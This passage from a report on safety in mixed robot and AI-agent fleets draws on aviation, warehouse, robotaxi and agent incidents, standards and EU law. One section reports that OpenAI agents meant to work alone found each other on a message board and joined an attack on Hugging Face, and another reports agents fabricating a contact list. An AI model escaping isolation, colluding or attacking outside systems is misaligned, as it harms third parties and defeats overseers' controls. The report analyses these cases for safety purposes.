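Each SubT team used several types of robot, but a single group of engineers had integrated them and could change the software on all of them, so a warehouse that buys carts from rival makers can't easily copy the teams' approach. The scores also don't measure safety around people, because teams earned points for finding objects, and when a robot fell, its team lost only some equipment and a few messages.

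### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The accident illustrates what happens when two parties hold different models of the same situation. The official German account is BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

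The controller worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service. That night, the program that should have warned him of a conflict was out of service, and so was his main telephone line. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he was trying to reach another airport's tower on the reserve line until two minutes before the accident. Without the warning program, he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, so he needed to act at least 90 seconds before the collision. He gave his first instruction, for the Tupolev to descend, 44 seconds before the collision.

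Within seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. According to BFU's timeline of the last minute, one member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the instruction to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended, and they collided at 34,890 feet.

In the Überlingen collision, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. TCAS had no input for the controller's instruction, and the controller's screen did not display TCAS's instructions to the crews. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes BFU's conclusion that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan might also have worked if he had given the order earlier and the Boeing had stayed level.

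According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulations from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were ambiguous about whether TCAS or the controller had priority, and national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. US rules gave TCAS priority, but a guide for pilots described it as a back-up to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. BFU also criticised Skyguide's training and safety management, and the company accepted the criticism. In November 2003, ICAO gave TCAS instructions precedence over those of controllers.

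A warehouse needs a similar ranking in place before a cart's safety filter and the dispatcher give conflicting commands. Copying the aviation rule alone would not be enough, because it works by relying on the two aircraft's systems to coordinate which one climbs and which descends. If filters from makers A and B choose directions independently, both carts could follow their own filters and still swerve to the same side.

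### Three robots on a crowded grid

At Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots drive over the top of a grid of storage bins and lift out groceries. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided and a fire started. Nobody was hurt, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff had left before firefighters arrived. The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and took about 13 and a half hours to bring the fire under control.

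Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between robots but does not explain why they collided. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. A jammed wheel would need a different fix from an error in the program that assigns the robots' paths, so other operators can learn little from the statement about preventing such a collision. The robots were apparently all designed by Ocado, so the fire suggests that serious collisions can happen in uniform fleets as well as mixed ones.

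The case is more informative about limiting damage. Ocado had lost its whole Andover warehouse in 2019 after an electrical fault, as CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* notes, and then reviewed its fire safety. The company credits its fire measures, many of them from that review, with containing the Erith damage to less than 1 per cent of the grid. The site reopened two days after the fire, and its robots began filling orders again the following week. Even so, Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders. The expected loss from collisions is roughly

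collisions per year × average damage per collision.

Fire barriers and sprinklers reduce the damage from a collision even if nobody knows why the robots collided. Making collisions less likely would require a change to how the robots keep apart, and Ocado's statement mentions no such change.

### One error in thousands of cars

A robotaxi company usually runs the same driving software in all its cars and supports them through one remote service, so a fault in either can affect the whole fleet. Suppose a warehouse has 25 carts, and each stops on one night in 100. If they stop independently, five or more will stop on the same night about once in 220,000 nights. If every stop comes from a shared server, all 25 will stop together on one night in 100. Both cases average a quarter of a cart per night, so an operator who looks only at the average would not notice the difference.

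Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a fault in its cars from the autumn of 2025 to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a rule to keep out of the way of school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what others on the road intended to do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

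The older rule about blocking had a sensible purpose, but it became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions it relied on. In the warehouse, an improved model of the pickers could cause similar trouble with an old rule about giving way, so engineers would have to test every rule that uses a prediction whenever they change that prediction.

Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, though there had been no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them, so it could update them without waiting for customers to bring them in.

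The problem continued after the update. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The company may therefore have found one cause of the behaviour and missed another.

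A second fault appeared on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one Waymo car that drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, recalled 3,871 vehicles and finished updating them on 29 June.

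If one car misreads a row of cones, others with the same policy are likely to repeat the error wherever the layout is similar, whereas a human driver will probably read the cones correctly even if the previous driver did not. The first car's mistake should therefore count as a warning about all the others. Waymo's list of events includes no response between the first car and the seventh on 18 May. A fleet could respond faster if one car's entry into a closed lane automatically kept the others off that stretch of road until somebody had checked it.

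The remedy covered recognition of construction zones, prioritization of hazards, and speed. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of construction-zone incidents. While still working on the remedy, Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and filed another recall, for cars that entered closed lanes.

Having two versions of a system does not necessarily prevent a shared fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system. Waymo made operational changes the same day. Central control lets the company correct every car about as quickly as a faulty release can affect them.

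### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Delayed cars added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

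The company has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of λ per minute, and *c* workers each answer μ requests per minute. When λ is larger than *c*μ, the backlog grows every minute by

λ − *c*μ.

Twenty workers who each answer one request a minute can easily handle ten requests a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, 600 requests will be waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait half an hour for a reply. Cars stuck behind it may then need help too, which raises the request rate further.

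Asking for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one crossing. Waymo introduced the rule early in its deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. It failed when a large part of the fleet needed an answer at the same time. If every cart in the warehouse asked the dispatcher for permission at a blocked aisle, a power cut that closed all the automatic doors would expose the same weakness.

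SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, details the consequences in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This figure may count stops instead of separate cars, since it is about half of the 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's recall ten days earlier, which covered several cities.

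Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent.

Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it does so by removing some human checks at junctions where pedestrians have no signals either. The update doesn't increase the number of requests the staff can answer, so a different event that confuses many cars at once could still overwhelm them. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when its capacity would grow.

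A stoppage in Wuhan, China, is harder to explain. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected and that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". Passengers got out unhurt. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) gives the account of a passenger whose car stopped after a turn. The screen displayed an estimated wait of about five minutes for help. After ten minutes nobody had come, and when the passenger pressed the emergency button, a customer service worker blamed a network fault.

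The number of cars that stopped together suggests a shared cause, such as a server, a network or an update, but doesn't show which. One industry insider thought a safety self-check had probably triggered the stops. Stopping would be reasonable for a single car with a fault, but when a hundred cars stop at once, passengers may have to get out in traffic, and a few support workers can't reach them all.

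The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that officials stopped issuing new permits to any company in the industry and asked cities to review their services. Permits resumed after the review ended in late June, and by August passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in some outer districts of Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of what caused the outage. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same fault.

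### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Operators can also be wrong about which agents are connected. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, in which they were meant to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), carried out for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack that lasted several days. The isolation between the agents failed, though they were all OpenAI's and so not a mixed fleet. In the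 warehouse, any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as the notes on a shared map, should therefore count as a connection, even if nobody intended it as one.

### What the records leave out

None of these accidents arose because robots from two makers misread each other, as the carts did in the overtaking example. This may mean only that few such fleets exist yet, or that investigators haven't published their cases. The mixed SubT teams each had one integrator, and the SESAME drone trial used three drones of the same model. Überlingen comes closest, but there the conflicting instructions went to human crews, who had to choose between them. For fleets that mix makers, the records are mainly useful for identifying links that can fail, and can't be used to estimate how often those links will fail.

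Even records that count failures usually omit the number of opportunities for failure. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came from 3,067 cars over roughly eight weeks. That is one citation in about 2,000 encounters if each car met a stopped school bus once a week, or one in about 256 if each met only one in the whole period. Neither figure includes violations that police did not see. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the company's recall report does not give the rate. Waymo's more than 100 million driverless miles are useful for estimating the rate of ordinary crashes, but much less useful for assessing safety during city-wide power cuts, since very few of those miles can have been driven in one.

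Near misses could provide more cases if people recorded them, and could help prevent accidents if people acted on them in time. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The pilots saw each other just in time. Japan's investigators asked ICAO to settle which instruction had priority, but they published their report 17 months after the near miss, and eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. That near miss injured people and led to an official inquiry, but if a cart stops five centimetres from another, nobody will know unless its software saves the distance and somebody looks at it.

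Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose systems failed. Waymo's post about the power cut mentions response delays and congestion but not the ambulance or the blocked firefighters, which city officials reported. Waymo also wrote the recall reports, although a regulator receives them and can investigate further. At Erith, the company blamed a collision before the fire brigade was ready to name a cause.

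The Überlingen collision is better documented than the Hugging Face incident because an independent agency had the radar tracks and cockpit recordings, which let it reconstruct the last minute second by second. The Hugging Face investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After a collision in a mixed warehouse, an investigator would need similar access from the makers of both carts, the drone and the dispatcher. The operator could most easily secure that access before buying the machines, by requiring each maker to keep synchronised logs and release them after an accident.

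## Expert reports, standards and laws

An operator who wants both makers' logs after a collision has to demand them in the purchase contract. Experts have begun to work out what else such agreements should contain. Gradient Institute's 2026 study for the Australian industry department examines AI agents that interact across organisations, drawing on published research and consultations with ten people from industry. It covers only agents built on language models, so its advice applies directly to the dispatcher but only by analogy to the carts.

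They distinguish three situations by how much control the parties share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share infrastructure, such as message formats and identity registers. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties, and no common rules bind them.

The warehouse is hard to classify because the operator owns all the carts but could neither inspect nor delay maker B's brake update. Ownership suggests singular governance. Gradient Institute also uses that label when a vendor runs an agent for an organisation, because it treats the two as jointly deploying one agent. But if the operator classified the warehouse by ownership, it would choose controls that it can't carry out. It would do better to ask who can change a cart's behaviour without permission. Both makers can,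 so the operator needs an agreement with them.

### Who can apply each control

Gradient Institute lists possible controls for each failure and identifies who could apply them. The table gives some examples.

| Failure | One organisation in control | Several organisations with common rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misread messages | Fixed forms for messages | Agreed vocabulary; infrastructure that enforces the forms | Treat unknown agents as untrusted |
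| Errors or harmful instructions spread | Varied models; return to a saved state | Monitored channels; labels that show where data came from | Signed tools that agents can verify before use |
| Nobody can tell which agent caused harm | Full logs and an identity for each agent | Shared tamper-evident log; identities that everyone can verify | Voluntary registers, where they exist |
| Agents that passed alone fail together | Tests of the whole system | Compulsory joint tests | Tests with simulated attackers |

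A fixed form helps because an empty field is easy to notice. In one of the study's examples, an assistant passes on a travel request in ordinary language and leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would see that the departure city was blank and ask for it. A warehouse form could have separate fields for "clear of people" and "clear of obstacles", which would prevent the misunderstanding between the route planner and the drone's agent. The two makers would still need to agree on what each field means.

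Some controls work only if one party can impose them on everyone. Suppose both makers' carts share a few chargers. If maker A programs its carts to leave chargers free for others, maker B's carts may use them more. Gradient Institute cites simulations in which language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted shared resources such as fish stocks, although they could have used them sustainably. The study concludes that the shared framework must enforce limits. In the warehouse, whoever controls the chargers could set a quota for each fleet.

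Gradient Institute suggests limiting each human reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Supervisors can also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Pausing a program that processes insurance claims usually only delays the claims. But during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked emergency vehicles while waiting for help, so a robot fleet also needs safe places to wait.

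### What the advice rests on

The ten consultations are the study's main evidence about current practice. Gradient Institute says the organisations it consulted included online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that supply agents. By mid-2026, companies often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks. One might pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time.

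The study did not count answers as a survey would, and it does not mention robot operators among those it consulted, so it can't show how often companies fail to integrate mixed fleets or what such failures cost. It also suggests that much of the advice on using agents from several companies together is based on little practical experience. In one of its examples, Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

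Some of the study's figures are less certain than they look. It cites Cemri and colleagues for the claim that about one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents, but that share depends on a broad definition of coordination. It also says that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, which is the higher of the two results in the underlying research. Fixed forms and varied models may still be worthwhile, but these percentages don't show how much either would reduce accidents.

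Errors can spread even among agents built on different models. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Gradient Institute recommends using different models to reduce shared errors, but acknowledges that this group was already mixed. A record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have been more useful here than a mix of models.

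### Testing the group as well as its members

Gradient Institute's 2025 report is for organisations that control all their agents. It describes six ways in which such a group can fail:

- One agent's error spreads to others.
- Agents misunderstand each other or lose information.
- Agents built on similar models share a weakness.
- Agents adopt each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
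- Agents pursue goals that make sense individually but harm the group's result.

The report explains how to analyse these failures but leaves each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable and how to treat them. The 2026 study adds controls and extends the analysis to agents from other organisations.

The 2025 report recommends starting tests in simulation and increasing the possible harm only gradually. It also recommends combining several methods, because any one test may not measure what it is supposed to. For example, a simulated aisle in which pickers always walk forwards could reliably show a low collision rate but miss collisions with pickers who suddenly turn back. A trial with a moving dummy might expose the problem.

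*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors, including researchers, developers and officials, from 13 countries. They revised its companion report through written comments and discussions in person. The companion report compares government guidance with practices that companies describe, and treats similar recommendations from several sources as a sign of agreement. The contributors call their findings exploratory. This agreement shows what experts consider sensible, but it doesn't show that a practice prevents accidents. Many of the examples also come from companies describing their own products.

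Multi-agent stability is one of the companion report's ten principles. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and analyse how errors could spread and build up. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should test them together. The report also cites a recommendation from the security organisation OWASP to limit in advance how much damage one fault can do. In the warehouse, this might mean using a new policy on only five carts at first.

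*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Lewis Hammond and many other researchers wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, such as when two carts both wait forever at a crossing. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals, such as when carts compete for one charger. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that people don't want.

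All these reports support testing agents together, but they differ on who should do it. The companion report gives the main task to the deployer and adds that developers may need to coordinate. Gradient Institute's 2026 study argues that no single participant can properly evaluate a system that spans several organisations, so the agreement between those organisations should require joint tests. If that is impossible, an organisation can simulate the other parties' agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how those agents work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report warns that companies may not want to expose proprietary systems to each other, an obstacle that the companion report notes could affect any joint test.

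A warehouse operator has an advantage here because it has both makes of cart and can run them in one aisle without seeing either maker's code. But such a test covers only the software versions running that day. Four products with three versions each make 66 possible pairs of versions, and a thirteenth version adds 12 more. Testing pairs would also miss dangers that arise only among three or more robots, such as a cart caught between two others.

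The operator therefore needs to know when software changes. The companion report's principle on identity is that model developers should announce important changes, and deployers should renew an agent's credentials when its model changes. If maker B's carts lost their credentials after every update, the dispatcher could keep them out of shared aisles until somebody had measured their braking. This works only if maker B recognises gentler braking as an important change.

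### What a common interface carries

Makers of mobile robots already have a common interface for exchanging some information, called VDA 5050. The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA developed it with support from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to VDA's *Industry 4.0 and intralogistics*, anyone can suggest a change, and the two associations decide whether to adopt it. VDA 5050 is therefore an industry agreement about messages, and its existence is not evidence about accidents.

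VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* describes the job and status data that pass between a central control system and mobile robots. For example, the control system could send a cart to a shelf, and the cart could report its position and any fault. VDA (2026) released version 3.0 in April, the first version to account for the main characteristics of robots that navigate freely.

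None of this certifies that the carts are safe together. *What is the VDA 5050?*, by KIT IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that supported the work, explains that VDA 5050 is a communication interface and that the robots themselves must meet local safety standards. A cart could send and receive every message correctly and still need more room to stop than the dispatcher allows. VDA 5050 standardises messages but does not establish that their contents are true, and the same applies to MCP and A2A for software agents.

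Version 2 of the interface already had a data sheet on which a maker could enter a vehicle's maximum deceleration. The dispatcher could use that figure to plan routes, but it is a poor basis for the gap between carts. A safe gap must allow for the weakest braking to be expected, for example with a heavy load on a wet floor. A ConSert could supply that value.

The interface alone would not solve the overtaking problem either. Its messages pass between each robot and the central control system, whereas maker B's rule relied on direct radio reports between vehicles. Somebody would have to add an equivalent report through the dispatcher, require maker A's carts to send it, and make sure it arrived in time.

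The US robotics organisation MassRobotics published an interoperability standard in 2021. Robots from different makers use it to report details such as their identity, position, speed and availability. The standard is mainly for sharing status, and other software assigns jobs. It does not guarantee a safe stopping distance.

### When a changed fleet needs a new assessment

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It treats several machines as one assembly if somebody arranges and controls them to achieve the same end, so that they "function as an integral whole". Whoever creates the assembly takes on a manufacturer's duties for the whole, including assessing its risks.

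This could matter when the warehouse adds maker B's carts. Each maker has to assess its own product. If the operator, or a company it hires, links the two makes so closely that they work as one machine, whoever links them also has to assess the combination. That assessment would have to cover whether maker B's overtaking rule still works next to maker A's carts.

The answer is less clear if the carts steer themselves and only receive jobs from the same dispatcher, because they might then count as separate machines that share a floor. Even then, EU workplace law requires the operator, as an employer, to provide equipment that workers can use safely. The operator therefore can't rely on the makers' separate assessments when combining the machines creates a new danger for the pickers.

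The regulation also covers changes to a machine already in use. It calls a physical or digital change a substantial modification if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The change makes further protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

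A business that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the affected part of an assembly. It must reassess the risks, document the result and declare that the machine meets the rules.

Maker B's brake update would probably fail the first condition, because maker B planned it. Maker B remains responsible for its own cart, and the longer stopping distance may be acceptable for that cart alone. But the dispatcher's gap is part of the combined system, and whoever is responsible for that system has to review the gap. They can do so only after learning of the update, so a purchase contract could require advance notice of any change to braking, sensing or rules for giving way.

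The result could be different if the operator trained a new policy on recordings from the whole fleet and installed it on maker B's carts without the maker's involvement. Suppose the carts then cornered faster and needed extra measures to stop them tipping over. All three conditions would seem to hold, so the operator would take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified carts. If maker B had planned and supplied the same policy, the maker would still be responsible for assessing the carts.

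A policy can also increase risk without meeting the third condition. For example, it might bring carts closer to pickers while the existing scanner and brakes are still enough to prevent a collision. The operator, as an employer, would still have to consider the change, although it might not become a manufacturer.

The rules are stricter when learning affects the safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A program that keeps learning how to recognise people and trigger the brakes could fall under this rule. A learned route planner would be easier to keep outside it if the machine has a separate, conventional scanner and brakes.

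The EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems require measures against another danger of continued learning, feedback loops in which a system's outputs distort its later operation (see the companion report). The false label in aisle 4 created such a loop. Where those provisions apply, a provider would have to look for such loops in the fleet's shared data as well as in each cart's software.
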